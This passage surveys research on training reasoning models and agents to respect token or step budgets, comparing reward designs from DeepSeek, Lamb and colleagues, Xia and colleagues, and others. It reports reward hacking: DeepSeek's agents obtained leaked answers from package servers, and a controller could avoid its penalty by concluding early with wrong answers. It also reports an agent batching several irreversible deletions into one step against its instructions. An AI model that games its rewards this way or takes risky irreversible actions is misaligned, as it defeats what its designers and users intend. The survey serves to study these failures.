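Here b₀ is the lowest effort level used in training, and λ₀ is the penalty weight at that level. Raising the effort by τ points divides the weight by about 2.7. The algorithm compares answers only with others written at the same effort level, so a high-effort answer isn't marked down for being longer than a low-effort one.

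The reason for an exponential schedule comes from the same calculation as the opening example of an agent with diminishing returns. Let p(C) be the probability of solving a problem after C tokens. Below the maximum deduction, the best length is the one at which another token adds exactly as much to p(C) as it costs:

p′(C) = λ(b)

DeepSeek assumes that the gain from another token also falls roughly exponentially, as a × exp(−C/s), where a is the gain at the start and s measures how slowly the returns fade. Setting this equal to the price and solving for C gives

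C = s × log(a/λ₀) + (s/τ) × (b − b₀)

Equal steps in effort therefore add equal numbers of tokens. Suppose s is 4,000 tokens and τ is 25. Going from effort 25 to 50 adds 4,000 tokens, and so does going from 50 to 75, although the second step reduces the penalty per token by much less. If the penalty per token fell linearly with effort, equal steps would add few tokens at first and many near the top of the scale.

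DeepSeek presents this as a local approximation that leaves out several features of real training. For example, the effort instruction may change how the model approaches a problem as well as how long it works. Still, measured lengths rose smoothly with effort. Raising effort from 25 to 100 increased average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many tokens.

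The effects of the same increase in effort varied widely by task. On the AIME 2026 competition, the average response grew from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens, and accuracy reached 100%. On MathArena Apex 2025, a set of much harder problems, the average response grew from 29,100 to 86,100 tokens, and accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6%. In DeepSeek's model, the extra length is proportional to s, so returns would diminish about eight times more slowly on the harder set. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the extra effort added only 1.3 points.

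Effort levels between 60 and 80 achieved most of the maximum accuracy with less than half the tokens. The last step to 100 made coding agents' work 1.6 to 1.8 times as long for little improvement. In a separate comparison of three programs for running such agents, token use always rose with effort, but accuracy sometimes leveled off or dipped.

DeepSeek's public service offers low, high and max presets, which correspond to effort levels of 50, 75 and 100. Its benchmark comparisons list Anthropic's Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the open model Kimi K3 at "Max", so other developers' models have graded settings too.

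If the maximum deduction D is smaller than the reward for a correct answer, a long correct answer still scores above a wrong one. But once a response has incurred the full deduction, further tokens don't lower its score. With a deduction of 0.01 points per 1,000 tokens and a maximum of 0.5, for example, the penalty stops growing after 50,000 tokens. A hard budget, by contrast, doesn't penalize tokens within its limit and restricts only those beyond it.

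The deduction also counts only reasoning tokens, the same arrangement that led the small models built for phones to move their reasoning into the answer. It applies only during training, so a low-effort response can still run long after training ends.

DeepSeek reports that its agents often tried to exploit flaws in their environments during reinforcement learning, for instance by obtaining leaked answers from software package servers. Comparing how often this happens at effort 25 and effort 100 on the same tasks would directly test whether a larger penalty on thinking makes an agent less likely to exploit a flawed objective.

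## Agents told their allowance: a comparison of training rewards

A model that answers a mathematics problem uses its tokens in a single response, but an agent that runs errands on someone's phone works over many turns and has to decide at each one how much of its allowance to use. Developers usually leave this decision to software outside the model, such as a planner. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), from Apple and the University of Oxford, trained agents to make the decision themselves in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They compared ten rewards that depend on the budget, ranging from a hard budget to an additive penalty.

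### Showing the agent what is left

The agents were two open models from the Qwen3.5 family, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. Most of the tests were in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which an agent carries out a person's requests by writing Python code, one block per turn. The code uses API calls to look up or change information in the apps. The other environment was BabyAI, a grid world in which the agent moves around and handles objects but sees only a seven-by-seven area in front of it.

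In AppWorld, the budget limited steps (blocks of code), API calls or tokens, including reasoning tokens. In BabyAI, it limited turns. The researchers trained a separate agent for each combination of resource, environment and model size, for a total of eight settings. Within a setting, each training run had one of six budgets, picked at random. For the larger model in AppWorld, the step budgets ranged from 10 to 29. The agent received its budget in the initial instructions and a message with the amount left after every turn.

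Telling the models their budget did little by itself. Before training, the larger model solved 37% of AppWorld tasks within a budget of 36 steps, and the smaller one solved 19%. With token budgets, the larger model stayed within its limit in fewer than half of its runs. Training on success alone made both models better at the tasks, but their usage still changed little with the budget stated in the instructions.

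### From a cutoff to a charge

Let R be 1 if the agent completes its task and 0 if it doesn't. C is the amount of the limited resource that it uses, and B is the budget. The table gives five of the rewards and what each would pay with a budget of 20 steps:

| Name | Reward | Solved in 10 steps | Solved in 30 | Gave up after 10 | Failed after 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trunc | R, with the run halted at B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
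| Gate | R if C ≤ B, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | R if C ≤ B, otherwise −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Linear-Cost | R − min(1, C/2B) | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| Dual | R if C ≤ B, otherwise R − F − ½ min(1, C/B − 1) | 1 | 0.55 | 0 | −0.45 |

(F is a fee for crossing the limit, here 0.2. Under Trunc, the runs of 30 steps end at step 20.)

In Trunc, a program outside the agent enforces a hard budget. In Gate, the same limit is part of the reward, and the run can continue past it. Both methods reward only success within the budget, so agents that perfectly maximized one reward or the other would succeed within the budget equally often.

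Gate-Neg also sets a cap, but with a full-point penalty for exceeding it. An agent that solves its task one step late scores lower than one that gives up in time.

Linear-Cost is an additive penalty of 1/(2B) per unit, up to twice the budget B. With a budget of 20 steps, each step subtracts 0.025 points, both before and after step 20, until the penalty stops growing at step 40. Up to that point, the agent gains from another step if it raises the chance of success by more than 2.5 percentage points. Doubling the stated budget halves the penalty per step, so the budget in the instructions works much like the effort level in DeepSeek's model. Lamb and colleagues credit DeepSeek with this form of reward.

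Dual applies no penalty within the limit. Beyond it, the agent loses the penalty F plus up to half a point more, depending on how far it overruns. The training algorithm learns a separate F for each budget, raising it when more than 5% of runs at that budget cross the limit and lowering it when fewer do. The target therefore limits how often the agent may overrun, rather than capping each run or setting an average budget. F can't exceed 0.5, so a success over the limit never scores below a failure within it.

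Two of the other five rewards use only one half of Dual, either the fee or the charge for size. The remaining three replace the sudden drop at the limit with a curve.

### Which agents succeeded within their budgets

The main measure was the share of tasks that an agent solved within its budget. At each budget, the researchers compared every agent with the best of the ten, then averaged the gaps over the eight settings:

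| Reward | Average gap to the best (percentage points) | Budgets at which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Dual | 2.92 | 10.8% |
| Gate | 3.33 | 12.4% |
| Linear-Cost | 3.75 | 11.6% |
| Gate-Neg | 6.00 | 16.1% |
| Trunc | 7.56 | 6.6% |

Sigmoid-Gate, one of the curves, was the reward that came first most often, at 20.1% of budgets. It applies no penalty up to the limit and a smoothly growing penalty beyond it. Its average gap was 3.82 points.

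Gate's good result surprised the researchers because the reward is so simple. Gate rewards an agent for exactly what the main measure counts, so at the budgets used in training, no agent could beat one that had fully maximized Gate. Dual's slightly smaller gap therefore can't come from a better objective. If the difference is real, Dual must be easier to learn from.

The same reasoning applies to Gate and Trunc, which differed by more than four points although they reward the same thing. Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times with a budget of 15 steps and solves it in time only once. Under either reward, the successful attempt earns 1, the others earn 0, and the algorithm makes the actions in the other seven less likely. Trunc ends those seven attempts at step 15, so training can discourage only the actions up to that point. Gate lets them continue, so training also discourages the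 actions past the limit. Lamb and colleagues think this extra signal gives Gate its advantage, though they did not test the explanation separately. Trunc does train faster, because it doesn't run the steps past the limit.

Dual did much better than either of its two penalties alone. The fixed penalty for overrunning left an average gap of 7.46 points, and the size-based penalty left 14.01. Early in training, when budgets are tight, all eight attempts at a task can overrun and fail. The fixed penalty then lowers all eight scores equally, so it cancels out when the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. The size-based penalty still gives a run that went two steps over a higher score than one that went ten steps over. When only some attempts overrun, the fixed penalty separates them from the rest by the same amount, however small the overruns are.

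The algorithm here doesn't divide scores by their standard deviation, so a small penalty can't become a strong incentive to be brief the way it did in some of the mathematics experiments.

Most of these comparisons rest on one training run per reward in each setting. For two of the rewards, the researchers trained the larger model with step budgets two more times. At medium budgets, the three agents trained with the penalty for size alone differed by about ten percentage points, while the three Sigmoid-Gate agents differed by a few. Averaging over eight settings reduces this noise, but the gap of 0.41 points between Dual and Gate is still far too small to show which is better.

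### Staying within the limit

The researchers also measured how often an agent finished within its budget when no program enforced it, whether or not the agent solved the task. Gate-Neg generally did best on this measure, but no reward produced perfect compliance across all settings.

The incentives help explain why. Under Gate, an agent that can no longer finish in time has no reason to stop, because giving up and overrunning both earn 0. Under Dual, even with the fee at its maximum, an agent that is certain to fail within the budget gains almost half a point by overrunning slightly if that makes success certain. Only Gate-Neg rewards every overrun less than any failure within the budget.

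Gate-Neg can also make an agent too cautious. Suppose an agent has few tokens left, and one more attempt has a 30% chance of finishing the task in time and a 50% chance of overrunning. The attempt scores 0.3 points on average under Gate but −0.2 under Gate-Neg, where giving up scores 0. Lamb and colleagues suggest that this caution may explain the successes lost under Gate-Neg. An agent that gave up on its first turn would comply every time and solve nothing, so a high compliance rate means little without the success rate.

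When agents exceeded their budget, those trained with Gate or Gate-Neg generally did so by comparatively little, although neither reward penalizes larger overruns more heavily. The researchers still recommend a cutoff wherever a budget is strict.

A gentler penalty can also reward an agent for giving up. In *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning*, Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a controller model to manage the reasoning of a second model, whose parameters stayed fixed. At each step, the controller receives the reasoning so far and the remaining share of the token budget. It then picks one of seven strategies, such as exploring an alternative, checking the work or concluding, and writes the opening words of the next step.

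The obvious reward gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts a penalty for exceeding the budget. Xia and colleagues point out that the controller can avoid this penalty by concluding before the other model has solved the problem. Suppose the penalty is half a point multiplied by the excess as a fraction of the budget, and reasoning for 50% over budget gives a 5% chance of solving a hard question. Continuing has an expected reward of 0.05 − 0.25 = −0.2 points, while a wrong answer within budget gets 0, so the controller does better to stop at once and accept a wrong answer.

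Their repair also charges for wrong answers that leave part of the budget unused. Let b be the fraction of the budget left at the end, which is negative after an overrun, and let α set the strength of the charge. The reward is then:

Correct answer: 1 + α min(b, 0)

Wrong answer: −α|b|

With α at 0.5, a wrong answer with 60% of the budget left loses 0.3 points, while a correct answer then earns the full point. In practice, the penalty does not apply when usage is within 10% of the budget, above or below.

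The controller first learned to imitate worked examples and then trained with the repaired reward. With a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, this second stage raised accuracy and reduced the number of tokens on all five benchmarks. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 56.7% to 60.0% and the average response shrank from 8,693 to 8,200 tokens. Without a controller, the model scored 51.3% with 13,031 tokens. On MATH-500, the model used 57% fewer tokens with the controller than without it, but its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 85.2%.

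After the repair, when the controller cannot solve a question, it scores best by using nearly all of its allowance. The reward therefore encourages it to use up the budget as well as stay within it, which is odd if the designer wants an agent to think less.

### Tight budgets and generous ones

An agent that works with different budgets can stay within them on average while exceeding the tight ones. Suppose half of its runs allow 10 steps and half allow 30. If it uses 18 steps every time, it stays below the average allowance of 20 but overruns in half of its runs. A limit on how often it overruns has the same weakness if the designer applies it to all the budgets together. With six equally common budgets and an overall limit of 5%, the agent could overrun in 30% of runs at the tightest budget and never at the others.

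Dual's separate fee for each budget is meant to prevent this. Frequent overruns at 10 steps raise the fee at 10 steps, even if the agent rarely overruns at 29. The agent can still overrun more often on hard tasks than on easy ones with the same budget, because the 5% target applies to their combined overrun rate. The overrun rate at a tight budget can also stay above 5%, because the fee is capped.

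Another way to handle several budgets is to train a separate model for each. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which its developers trained by reinforcement learning at several levels of reasoning effort. According to Lamb and colleagues, who took Gate-Neg from this work, the developers trained a separate expert for each level on agent tasks, using rewards that drop in a step at the limit. They then trained a single model to reproduce what the experts had learned. *Kimi K3 — a from-scratch implementation* (Rots, 2026), an independent reconstruction of the published design, has nine experts, one for each combination of domain and effort level.

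An expert trained for a single level can't offset overruns at that level by using less at another. However, users can choose only among the levels the developers prepared. Kimi's launch announcement (2026) mentions three: maximum, which was the default, and low and high, which were to follow. The agents that Lamb and colleagues trained accept any number as a budget. In AppWorld, those trained with the better rewards kept their advantage at budgets not used in training, including step budgets as low as 4 and as high as 36. Nobody has compared the two approaches on the same model.

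Without further training, the better agents kept most of their advantage on harder AppWorld tasks that involved unfamiliar apps, and on ASTRA, a separate benchmark of 3,116 personal-assistant scenarios with step budgets from 2 to 14. This is some evidence that agents can learn to work within a budget during training and continue to do so on new tasks, although ASTRA used the same Python interface as AppWorld and the agents still saw their remaining budget after every turn.

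Training with only one budget can do lasting harm to a model's ability to use a larger one. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports that a Nemotron model trained with a fixed limit of 1,000 tokens scored 9 percentage points below the original model on programming problems when both could use 64,000 tokens. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 1 point higher. Forcing trained models to write more did not restore the benefit they had gained from longer reasoning before training.

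A developer can also use both a cap and a penalty in training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a method in which the effort setting determines a token budget. A run that exhausts the budget ends without any reward for correctness. The method also applies a linear length penalty. The finished model solved 41% of the problems in DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, at an effort setting of 512, up from 35% about four fifths of the way through training.

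### Obedient but not mild

All ten rewards train an agent to succeed as often as possible, either within its allowance or with a penalty for exceeding it. None encourages it to settle for an adequate result. Suppose an agent with a budget of 29 steps is nearly sure after 12 that it has completed its task. Under Gate, it has reason to use the other 17 to make sure, as the broomstick did with its extra buckets.

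Lamb and colleagues report how often the agents succeeded, how much of their allowance they used and how far they exceeded it. They did not measure how extreme the solutions were, or whether a larger allowance made an agent more likely to exploit a flaw in the task. Higher usage generally went with solving more tasks, as one would expect when the score matches what the designer wants. A 9-billion-parameter model in a simulated set of apps may also find few harmful shortcuts, whatever its allowance.

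The experiments show that a step budget can lead agents to put several API calls into one block of code, which saves steps. The instructions advised them to do this. Agents trained on success alone made about one call per step. Those trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual made about 1.9 calls per step with a budget of 10 steps and between 1.5 and 1.6 with a budget of 32. The number of steps therefore understates how much a tightly limited agent does, and the tokens it uses for reasoning don't count towards a step budget.

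Fewer, larger steps also leave fewer chances to notice a mistake. AppWorld's general instructions are to write small pieces of code and to make sure everything works before any irreversible change. In one training run, an agent with two of its 15 steps left combined several deletions in a single block. In BabyAI, an agent with a budget of seven turns sent a seven-move trip to a door as one action, so it could not look around between moves. It finished its task in four turns.
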